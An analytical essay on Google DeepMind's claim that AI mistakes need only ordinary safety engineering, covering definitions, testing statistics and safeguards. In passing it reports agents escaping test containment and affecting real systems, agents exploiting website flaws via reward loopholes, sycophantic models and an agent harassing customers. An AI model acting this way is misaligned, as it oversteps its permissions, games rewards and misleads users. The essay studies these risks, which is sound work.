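# Whether AI mistakes need more than ordinary safety engineering

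## What an AI mistake is and why Google DeepMind set it aside

In AI safety, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing that it will. This meaning comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan by Shah, Irpan and colleagues that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published in April 2025. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning systems that match or exceed 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the ways such systems could do harm into mistakes and three other areas. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes with the system. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan spends about two pages on mistakes.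 DeepMind expects ordinary safety practice to deal with them, but whether it can is disputed.

The full definition has three conditions, each of which excludes a neighbouring area of risk. First, the system did not know that its outputs would cause harm its developer did not intend, which excludes misalignment. Second, the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it, which excludes misuse. Third, the sequence of outputs was short, so the society around the system stayed roughly the same while it ran. Harm that builds up slowly enough for people to step in is classed as a structural risk.

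The plan's main example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) that runs a power grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power outage. In a real case, AI systems treated sarcasm as serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Hospital staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system with access only to the digital records may make bad decisions because it is missing something everyone on the ward knows. Shah and colleagues also worry about systems that split a problem into nested sub-problems. The part working on a detail may lack information about the overall goals, and the part assembling the answer may lack information about how the details were produced. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster,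 before which upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough.

None of these examples is what the plan calls severe harm, an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold vague. Any harm that happens regularly falls below it, so a fatal crash of a self-driving car does not count, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. This implies that regular harm never counts as severe, however large the total grows. The permanent destruction of humanity does count, and they think society should decide where the line falls between these cases.

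The distinction matters because it determines how much must be done in advance. For most risks, the plan's preferred approach is to release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That approach doesn't work for severe harm, because waiting for the first case would be too dangerous. Leaving mistakes out of a plan for severe harm is therefore mostly a bet that the first bad ones will be survivable and that people will learn from them.

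Safety engineering is the established practice of finding hazards, designing them out or containing them, testing, and learning from accidents. On a power grid, engineers work out what could overload a line, fit a relay that disconnects the line when the current is too high, test the relay, and investigate if a blackout happens anyway. The relay works whether a tired operator or a computer program sent the excess power, and much of DeepMind's argument rests on that intuition.

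### The argument, premise by premise

Shah and colleagues make their case in a paragraph of the summary and a short section on mistakes, which together give five premises.

1. **There is no adversary.** Nobody is hunting for the gap in the defences. In places where people do have to fear attackers, they build defences to withstand deliberate action, and those should stop an accident as well.
2. **Safeguards work about as well on AI errors as on human ones.** Testing and similar practices can drastically reduce the risk from human mistakes and should be similarly effective here.
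3. **Those safeguards have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely.** The summary adds that this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar.
4. **More capability means fewer mistakes.** Mistakes come from a lack of ability or of information, so a large part of the remedy is to make the systems better.
5. **Bans, shields and staging cover what remains.** Developers can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, put a separate check between a system's decision and its execution, and widen a system's use step by step as they find and fix faults.

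Google DeepMind concludes from these points that severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and that appropriate practice can reduce it further. For this reason, and because many people are already working to make AI more capable, it does not treat mistakes as a major focus for work on severe harm and leaves them outside the paper's scope. It considers severe harm from a mistake most plausible in the development of harmful technologies and in military use.

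The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The good record with human error is evidence about AI only if the safeguards behind that record also work for AI. Shah and colleagues say only that they "should" and refer generally to Nancy Leveson's work on safety engineering. They do not compare how people fail with how AI systems fail. The caveat in the third premise also weakens their argument, since the safeguards deserve less credit to the extent that a high bar explains the clean record.

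Still, the decision is about priorities, so it could be right even if some of its premises are weak. A laboratory with limited staff has to give some risks lower priority. To overturn the decision, a critic would have to show that severe harm from mistakes is about as likely as severe harm from misuse or misalignment, or that preventing it takes methods nobody will develop as part of normal business. Evidence that AI systems make many mistakes would not by itself establish either point.

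### Three claims that are easily confused

A reader could conclude from this argument that mistakes usually do less harm than other AI failures, that they rarely cause severe harm, or that existing practice is enough to handle them. One of these beliefs can be true without the others. If a system makes ten thousand errors a year, and all but one waste a few minutes while the last poisons a city, the usual error is trivial but severe harm has still occurred. If a fleet of vehicles kills someone every week, its typical error is dreadful, though no single event comes near the threshold for severe harm. Severe harm might also be rare at present only because few AI systems control anything that could cause it, in which case its rarity is not evidence that existing safety practice works.

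Shah and colleagues state plainly that they find it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm". The phrase "by itself" leaves open that real incidents may mix several of their four areas.

Google DeepMind also considers existing practice sufficient, but with conditions. It says precautions of the kind used in industrial safety are enough to "significantly reduce" severe risks, but doesn't claim they remove them. This holds "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems as well". Where someone needs greater assurance, it prescribes the bans, shields and staging described in the fifth premise in addition to routine testing.

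Google DeepMind never claims that mistakes usually do less harm. If anything, it leans the other way, conceding that the potential harm from mistakes increases significantly as AI systems become more agentic and their outputs increasingly affect the real world. A cook can reject bad advice about pizza before it does any damage, but an agent that controls a power grid acts without a person in between. This concession is in tension with the premise about capability, because better systems may make fewer errors, but people also give them more important work, so each remaining error does more harm. The section on mistakes contains no estimate of which effect is larger.

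### What it means for a system to "know"

The definition depends on what the system knew, and Shah and colleagues use "knew" very broadly. They ask whether the harmful output had **intrinsic reasons**, meaning causes that the system could in principle have predicted and that must therefore be present in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put such a cause into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. They compare such causes to a person's unconscious biases. **Extrinsic reasons** lie in surroundings that nobody told the model about. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral.

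Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment when an AI system causes it for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. This definition covers much of what most people would call error. It includes a system that rejects loan applicants from minority groups because of a statistical bias, and a share-trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its insider deals are legitimate. It also includes an assistant that flatters users. In one experiment they cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80 per cent of the time.

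The remaining harms, which the plan counts as mistakes, come from missing context, missing ability, or facts about the world that nothing in the system could have revealed. As an example of the last, the plan imagines a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like the fictional ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*. The plan's guiding idea against misalignment is to find out everything the system knew when it produced an output. This does not help when the system did not know about the danger either, and Shah and colleagues accept that such cases "require different approaches". So even by their account, mistakes are not simply an easier version of misalignment, which they did choose to work on.

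Suppose an AI system that sets the chlorine dose at a town's waterworks triples the dose one night, and several hundred people fall ill. That afternoon, a technician had fitted a faulty sensor and mentioned his doubts about it only to a colleague. Nothing in the model or its training pointed to the problem, so the reason is extrinsic and the overdose is a mistake.

Suppose instead that he had typed his doubts into the maintenance log and the system had read them. A probe would have found the sensor marked as unreliable in the model's internal activity, yet the system still raised the dose. The reason for the overdose is now intrinsic, so it counts as misalignment. The overdose would also be misalignment if the sensor had worked perfectly but training had penalised the system for germs in the water and never for excess chlorine, even though nobody at the waterworks would call the system hostile.

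The townspeople are just as ill in each case, and a valve that capped the dose would have protected them every time. This is a slight problem for DeepMind's categories, which are meant to group harms by the measures that prevent them. The repairs afterwards would still differ, because a gap in communication and a faulty training signal need different fixes. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to test the claim. Incident reports record what happened but hardly ever what a probe would have found, so a count of "AI errors" cannot directly confirm or refute it. The claim that mistakes are the lesser worry also becomes much broader than the one Shah and colleagues made if readers take "mistakes" in its everyday sense.

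Other researchers distinguish mistakes from safety problems differently. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies the harm that agents operating a computer as a person would can cause when following innocent instructions. It examines whether the agent's written reasoning shows deliberate planning towards the harm. If the agent slipped while pursuing a harmless goal, the paper calls the case a "general mistake" and attributes it to limited capability. If the harmful act was part of the plan, the paper treats it as a safety problem that better capability alone will not fix. This test would probably classify the waterworks system that read the log and raised the dose anyway as mistaken, while DeepMind's classifies it as misaligned.

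Some behaviour can't be classified as simply extrinsic or intrinsic. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studies agents trained to be helpful that run into errors in their working environment. Even with no attacker present, they can shift from carrying out the task reliably to unguided exploration that includes harmful and unsafe actions. The error comes from outside the model and so seems extrinsic, but the readiness to keep trying things afterwards comes from the model and is hard to see as anything but intrinsic.

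### Agreement and objection from Zvi Mowshowitz

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted this part of DeepMind's plan more readily than most. DeepMind relies on standard engineering practices, which he would broaden to ordinary practices of every kind. He thinks fixing mistakes is what intelligence is for, and that without an intelligent opponent, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to solve the problem as they would any other. If one AI causes another to go wrong, he calls that a structural risk.

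Mowshowitz later doubts that AI mistakes are simply a matter of skill that developers will fix as capability rises. He expects increasingly important mistakes for a long time and thinks "we need a plan to deal with that", though he has no objection to DeepMind leaving the plan for another document. He also says that taking the precautions people would take with any other new technology would be a considerable improvement on today's standards. If he is right, DeepMind's phrase "as long as we continue" assumes a practice that AI developers have not yet adopted.

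He reads the four areas as a list of who is at fault, and objects that it leaves out the human who gives a mistaken order that the AI carries out exactly as intended. He suggests widening the category to include human mistakes as well as AI mistakes.

Read literally, the definition leaves a smaller gap than he suggests. If the user meant no harm and the system didn't know harm would follow, the case already counts as a mistake. If the system knew and went ahead against the developer's wishes, it counts as misalignment. But the remedies do fit badly. A more capable system will carry out a wrong order more competently, so the extra capability gives no protection unless the system also questions the order. A shield might catch the result, but nothing in the fourth premise would.

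*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) closes this gap with a definition based on the person who deploys the agent. It defines unintentional harm as harmful behaviour by an agent whose operator did not seek the harmful outcome. The agent may misread its goal or pursue it too hard, the operator may set the task up wrongly, or content the agent encounters may redirect it. For example, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent might swamp another company's service with requests, or an agent told to reduce cancellations might find that guilt-laden messages work and end up harassing customers. DeepMind would probably count the harassment as misalignment, since the agent is exploiting a badly specified goal, and when a web page with planted instructions redirects an agent, an adversary is involved. Figures for unintentional harm in this sense therefore cover far more than what DeepMind calls mistakes.

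Mowshowitz also thinks that the definition of misalignment relies too heavily on intrinsic reasons, and that one should look instead at a system's outputs and results. Judged by results, the overdoses at the waterworks would all count as the same problem.

### DeepMind's position since April 2025

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the announcement that accompanied the plan, called mistakes "accidents" and gave the same two priorities, misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind has not changed its mind, as far as its published safety framework shows. The framework contains the company's rules for recognising and handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Google DeepMind has revised it twice since the plan came out, in September 2025 and April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*). The April version (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*,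 2026) sets capability thresholds for misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and manipulation) and for AI research combined with misalignment, but none for mistakes. Google leaves risks outside the framework to its general responsibility practices and promises to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe harm.

Individual staff have made less settled remarks. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, quotes a senior research scientist at the laboratory as saying that any system at scale will naturally fail. The headline presents this as an admission by the company, but one researcher's comment does not establish that. The comment is also compatible with the 2025 argument that mistakes happen all the time and very rarely become severe.

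Whether DeepMind denies mistakes special treatment depends on what the treatment would be. It could mean limits on deployment, which the plan already recommends by proposing to ban AI from situations where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm.

It could also mean dedicated research, which the plan excludes only from its work on severe harm. DeepMind does such research elsewhere. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report, describes a DeepMind robot model trained to notice people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical hazards. Vikas Sindhwani, who leads the robot-safety team, calls the step from screens to physical action a profound escalation of risk. The report also cites tests by a group called Robocurve, in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of trials, and in 88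 per cent when the researchers blurred the camera images. Poor information evidently made the robots much less safe, as one would expect from DeepMind's account of mistakes. However, some trials began with a dangerous instruction, so the figures include something closer to misuse as well as mistakes.

New standards are the remaining possibility. Shah and colleagues want wider agreement on standards for AI safety in general but propose none for mistakes in particular. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin that there was still work to do in bringing the safety practices of biology and the nuclear industry into AI, according to Infobae's *Google alerta sobre los ataques de inteligencia artificial* (2026). He called for an international standards body with rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. He was responding to a run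 of incidents in which AI agents had exploited security flaws in websites. Anthropic, which developed some of those agents, traced its own cases to faults in training that rewarded models for finding loopholes. Those cases count as misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, so they are little evidence of how often mistakes happen. Hassabis's remark about other industries is still relevant to mistakes, because the 2025 argument is that safeguards developers "continue to apply" will provide protection, and by his account the AI industry has not finished adopting them.

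## What the absence of an adversary changes

The first premise of DeepMind's argument, that mistakes have no adversary behind them, looks strongest when we compare how ordinary users and attackers come upon a fault. Suppose that one request in a billion makes an AI system do something lethal. If ordinary users send a million requests a day, one of them will send the lethal request about once every three years. An attacker who discovers it can send it immediately and repeatedly. The danger from attackers therefore depends on the worst input that exists, while the danger from accidents depends on how often ordinary use produces a bad one. A developer can estimate that frequency by testing the system on a representative sample of ordinary use, but can't learn from the sample how hard an attacker will look for a fault.

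To test defences against misuse, Shah and colleagues would give the red team, the people who play the attacker, extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. Testers looking for mistakes don't need to compensate for an attacker's effort. Repairs also last longer when there is no adversary, because nobody responds to them by looking for another way in.

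### How much a clean test record proves

A developer who has run many tests without a failure cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero, but can put an upper limit on it. By the **rule of three**, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who often read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident that the death rate is below about 3 per cent, but cannot rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

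The derivation is short. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good once n is above 30.

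If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If it then performs a million actions a day, the tests do not rule out 300 failures a day. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Failures at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
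| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in about 3 years |

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts, but the true failure rate can easily be high enough to matter. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 actions would cause 100 failures a day, yet it would have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

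It would also be wrong to treat the ceiling as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that using 95 per cent upper bounds for caution can backfire in later calculations. For example, an agent with 1,000 clean tests would look ten times as dangerous as one with 10,000, although nobody has seen either fail. The paper recommends using everything one knows about the event as well as the count of zero. A defender of DeepMind's position can fairly do this. If an agent controls nothing that could hurt anyone, its chance of causing severe harm is far below any bound from testing. But that confidence depends on what the agent controls, so it would no longer be justified if somebody connected the agent to a power grid.

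The rule can mislead if developers keep testing until they get the result they want. An agent that fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 tests has a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 in a row. If its developers make a repair that doesn't help after each failed attempt and then start again, they have a 64 per cent chance of getting a clean run within 20 attempts. Reporting only that run would make the agent look much safer than it is.

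Testing can also reject a good system. Suppose a hospital will accept one failure in 10,000, and an agent fails only half as often. Under the rule of three, the agent must pass 30,000 tests without a failure, which it would do only 22 per cent of the time. The hospital could instead allow some failures and estimate the rate directly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains (2026)*, a paper on testing AI systems for their intended operating conditions, gives a formula for the number of random test cases this takes, which is about 77,000 for the hospital.

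Developers can repair the kinds of failure they have seen, but they also need to know how many kinds remain unseen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this like a naturalist's problem of estimating, from past sightings, how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. Its method continually updates an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than an older one that does not allow for repeated checking.

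This is better than testing until the budget runs out, but it doesn't account for how severe the unseen failures are. A developer who stops testing when the probability of an unfamiliar failure is one in 1,000 per session, and then runs a million sessions a day, could see 1,000 sessions with such failures on the first day. Most might be trivial, but the rarest kinds of failure are the last to appear in a sample, and a failure that causes severe harm is likely to be among them.

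### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers have faced this problem for decades in aircraft control and nuclear plants, where the usual target has been a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires running it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

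Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using an even stricter example. Their system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would run for 114 years before one failed. They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

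Finding and fixing faults does not get round the limit either. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which researchers repeatedly ran six programs, removed each fault that appeared, and measured the failure rate again. In one program the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth, but each fault was harder to find than the one before. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli quote Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, who wrote that even if a system had become this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

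Unlike the aircraft engineers, AI developers can run many copies of an agent in simulation. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. Someone still has to decide whether each action was right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this can take much longer than running the program. Developers increasingly give this work to another AI system, and Li and colleagues extend their method to such automated judges, using a smaller number of reliable labels to keep the statistics valid. A more basic difficulty is that the simulation must contain whatever causes the rare failure. If its designers did not think of a technician who mentions a faulty sensor only to a colleague, no amount of simulated work will test that case.

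Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. They thought few real systems would qualify, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. An AI system that answers yes or no on a few large decisions might come closer to qualifying than an agent that acts all day, if someone could check its answers quickly and reliably.

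A failure rate that is acceptable for a single aircraft could be far too high for a popular AI agent, because so many copies can run at once. A million agents working round the clock accumulate nearly nine billion hours in a year, so a target of one severe failure per billion hours would still allow about nine a year.

Most current agents are still far from this limit. *ANI-Gamut (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, adopts a standard from telephone and internet carriers under which an agent should damage an existing service in no more than about one run in 100,000. No current system is near it. Showing that an agent meets the standard would take 300,000 clean runs, but an afternoon of testing is enough to show that an agent breaks something in one run out of 20. Where failures are this common, testing works as DeepMind's premise implies.

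### What engineers use besides tests

Since nobody can test for a million years, engineers justify very low failure rates partly by understanding how the system works. A relay on a power grid has few parts, obeys well-known physics, and can fail in only a small number of ways, so an engineer can check them one by one. For critical software, engineers can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The proof does not help if the specification is wrong. Butler and Finelli also caution that experiments cannot show which design method works best at such low failure rates.

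Engineers may also put a simple backup beside a complicated controller. Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99.99 per cent sure the backup contains no fault. If the doubts about the two are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100 million. No feasible amount of testing on the controller alone could have shown a failure rate that low. The calculation works only because the backup is simple enough to justify the engineers' confidence that it has no fault.

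Nobody can currently produce evidence of this kind for large neural networks. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which no engineer can inspect the way they would inspect the parts of a relay. Many of their tasks also lack a specification. For example, nobody has written down precisely what counts as good advice on a hospital ward. Mathematicians can prove narrow statements about small networks, such as that the output stays within a certain range for certain inputs, but that is far from proving that an agent will run a grid safely.

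Checking the written reasoning that many models now produce can catch errors, but it is no substitute for inspecting the design. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contrasts this reasoning with older expert systems, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect. A modern model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its answer, even when the answer is correct.

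Even a complete proof about the network would not rule out a mistake caused by something outside it, such as an unreported sensor fault. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, but assessing mistakes requires looking at the wider setting. The proofs therefore have to be about the equipment around the network, and a valve that caps the chlorine dose is simple enough to verify. This supports DeepMind's recommendation of shields more than its reliance on testing.

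### Whether the tests resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions the system will face. Test sets often don't meet this assumption. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by changing the names and dates in 100 basic scenarios, and the agent behaves the same way each time a scenario recurs, the developer learns about as much as from 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

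Conditions also change after the tests end. The chlorine system at the waterworks may have run safely for thousands of nights, all with a working sensor. That record is good evidence that the system will be safe on another night with a working sensor, but it is almost no evidence about what will happen on the first night the sensor is faulty.

When developers know how real use will differ from their tests, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting the results by how often each class should occur in practice. If storms make up 1 per cent of the tests on a grid agent but 5 per cent of its operating time, each storm result counts five times as much. Li and colleagues also extend their bound to cases where the test tasks come from a known distribution that differs from real use. Both methods work only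 if someone knows what the difference is. If the tests contain no storms, developers have no storm results to weight.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates for agents that carry out tasks in many steps. It cautions that the certificates hold only under assumptions about the model of the task and about how test results transfer to other conditions. Audits do not test these assumptions, and changing them can substantially change the certified limit. The certificates concern dangerous capabilities, but a certificate against mistakes would need the same kind of assumptions.

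The system may also differ from the one that passed testing. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, and that it holds only for the exact configuration that produced the evidence. When a developer changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the documents the system can search, someone has to retest whatever the change affects. An agent that keeps a memory of past work can change its own behaviour without any update. A conventional aircraft controller stays the same until engineers modify it, and they expect to retest it when they do.

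Pan and colleagues describe how a small change might cause harm. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. Tests of the language model alone would miss the problem, as would tests of the whole assistant run before the procedure changed. This is an ordinary accident with no adversary, and representative testing would catch it only if the testers updated the test as the documents changed.

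### Agents that search

An adversary is dangerous to a tested system because it tries one thing after another until something works. An agent can be dangerous for the same reason, even with no wish to do harm, because developers train it to be good at trying other approaches when one fails. If any single action has a one in a million chance of hitting a gap in the system's safeguards, an agent that makes 100,000 different attempts has nearly a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

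The search does not have to be random. A grid agent told to reduce transmission losses may find that an unusual combination of open and closed switches saves a lot of energy. Perhaps no human operator has used that combination in 40 years, so nobody has checked the relay settings for it. The agent chose it because the figures looked good, but they may have looked good only because the calculation left out whatever made operators avoid it.

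An agent that searches for a solution is less dangerous than one that searches for harm. It reaches a harmful state only when that state also looks like success, while an attacker aims for harm directly. Test designers can account for the search by testing whole tasks, including failed attempts, instead of single answers. But they can't assume that the states an agent reaches will be as ordinary as its users' requests. In the *Agent Meltdowns* experiments, agents with innocent tasks turned to unsafe exploration after ordinary errors in their environment.

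There have also been cases outside the laboratory. Pan and colleagues point to tests of hacking ability in which agents broke out of their nominal containment, or used a route to the internet that was still open, and affected real systems. These cases are limited evidence about mistakes, because the testers had reduced or switched off ordinary safeguards and the tasks themselves called for attacking something. If the agents had information showing that they were outside the exercise, DeepMind's definition would also class the harm as misalignment rather than a mistake. Still, no human attacker chose those real systems as targets, and the agents reached them through their own search.

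The limits of testing are at least as serious for misuse as for mistakes, because an attacker can deliberately search for a gap that testing missed and exploit it. These limits therefore don't make mistakes more likely than misuse to cause severe harm, and DeepMind's comparison still holds. The claim that ordinary testing is sufficient is harder to defend, because catching the rarest and worst failures would require an impossibly large number of tests that accurately reproduce conditions nobody has foreseen.

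### Whether defences against attackers also stop accidents

DeepMind's other argument, that defences against attackers should also stop accidents, could make up for much of this. A defence that stops somebody who is trying as hard as possible to cause harm ought to stop somebody who is not trying at all. A defender would then not need to predict which mistakes an AI system will make.

The reasoning is correct for defences that limit what any actor can do. A cap on the chlorine valve protects the town from a saboteur, a tired technician and an AI system. A website that limits requests from each source can withstand a deliberate flood as well as the misconfigured price-monitoring agent described earlier. A backup that no account can delete is safe from both a thief and an assistant that deletes files by mistake. Even if the designers considered only attackers, these defences also protect against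 accidents.

Many other defences work by distinguishing malicious people from legitimate ones, and they let the legitimate ones through. Most of Shah and colleagues' measures against misuse are of this kind. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who seek dangerous capabilities, reserve some models for vetted users, and protect the model's files from theft. A doctor on the approved list who makes an innocent request will pass all these checks, but the agent may still recommend the wrong dose because the ward's staff told each other something they never wrote down.

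Measures against misalignment come closer to what is needed, because they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Access controls limit what the system can do, whatever its reasons. Monitoring also helps with mistakes if it examines what an action will do, but monitoring for concealment or bad intent may miss them, because an agent making an honest mistake shows neither.

Even good access controls don't prevent harm from actions that the agent needs permission to take. ANI-Gamut has a category for this, "dangerous success", in which an agent gets a new network service working and damages an existing one in the process. A firewall against intruders doesn't help, because the agent's job requires it to change the network's settings, and a good change and a bad one can use the same command. Telling them apart requires checking their effects on the services already running.

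The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a check stops 99 per cent of harmful actions and a company suffers ten attacks a year. About one attack will succeed per decade, which the company may find acceptable. Now suppose an agent behind the same check takes a million actions a day, and one in a million is harmful. That is 365 harmful actions a year, and three or four will get through. The check would probably catch a larger share of accidents than of planned attacks, because nobody is disguising the accidents. But a company that has measured its defences only against attackers does not know how much larger.

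Security measures can also make an accident worse. A door locked against burglars slows people escaping a fire, and a control system that locks out unfamiliar users may keep out the one engineer who could stop a faulty agent in time.

Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior operator, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The description would list permitted tools and targets, forbidden actions, and the conditions for stopping or asking for help. Engineers would then turn it into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. The agent could then take fewer harmful actions, but it would also be somewhat less useful. Some harmful actions would remain possible, because an agent that runs a power grid must be able to send power down a line, including one that needs maintenance nobody has told it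 about.

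## Whether safeguards against human error carry over to AI

Industries that handle dangerous things assume their staff will make mistakes. A chemical plant trains its operators well and still fits a relief valve in case one of them opens the wrong pipe. DeepMind's second premise is that such safeguards will work about as well when an AI system makes the mistake. The relief valve certainly will, and so will the relay on a power grid. Other safeguards depend on facts about people that engineers rarely write down, such as that people work slowly and want to stay alive.

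### What the safeguards assume about people

Engineers rarely rely on a single barrier. Suppose a plant has an alarm, an interlock (a device that blocks unsafe combinations of actions) and a relief valve, and each stops nine slips in ten. If they fail independently, one slip in 1,000 gets past all three, so an operator who slips once a week causes an accident about every 19 years. An AI system that is as likely as the operator to slip on any given action, but takes 1,000 times as many actions, would cause an accident about once a week. The barriers would work as well as before, but they had kept accidents rare partly because people act slowly.

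Licensing relies on human abilities coming in familiar combinations. A driving test samples a tiny part of driving, and the examiner trusts that anyone who can join a motorway safely can also tell a lorry from a bridge. AI abilities come in less familiar combinations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. No medical student could pass an exam that way, so medical examiners have never had to guard against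 it. However, a developer can test an AI system far more extensively than an examiner can test a student, and the results apply to every identical copy.

Cross-checks work when the two checkers make different mistakes. A nurse confirming a colleague's dose is unlikely to misread the same label at the same moment, but two copies of one model may well share the error. If a person checks the machine instead, the difficulty is keeping that person attentive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring human approval for every action would usually lose much of the benefit of automation, so people would either approve actions without really checking them or be outcompeted by a less safe system. Human errors also tend to be easier to recognize. A nurse notices 500 milligrams where she expected 50, but a model can give a wrong dose that is close to the right one and support it with a fluent explanation.

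Slowness also gives people time to recover. Many nuclear plants are designed so that operators don't have to act for the first half hour after a fault. Automated systems can use up that kind of margin almost immediately. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and high-frequency trading programs probably played a part. Regulators and exchanges responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. This partly supports DeepMind's position, since an automatic version of a familiar safeguard now does what people were too slow to do. But the new circuit breakers came only after the crash, and exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades, whereas a harmful dose of chlorine in a town's water can't be undone once people have drunk it.

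Investigation may work better on AI than on people, because engineers can replay an AI system's inputs hundreds of times, which they cannot do with a tired operator's night shift, and then install the repair on every copy. They may still not learn why the model acted as it did, and they can investigate only the accidents they hear about. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), aviation's success with incident reports inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. But airlines must report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public AI databases hold only what journalists found or somebody volunteered, while developers can keep much fuller records that outsiders cannot analyse. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is only beginning. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for serious incidents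 involving AI that poses systemic risk.

Finally, people have something to lose. A pilot may die in her own crash, and a careless operator may go to prison. Fear of such outcomes restrains people even in situations that no rule covers. A developer can train an AI system to act cautiously, but that caution may not extend to situations unlike those in training. The company then has something to lose, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this often works as a restraint. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a company's directors are far removed from the system's moment-to-moment decisions. Fear can also undermine safety, because it leads people to hide near misses that an automatic log would record.

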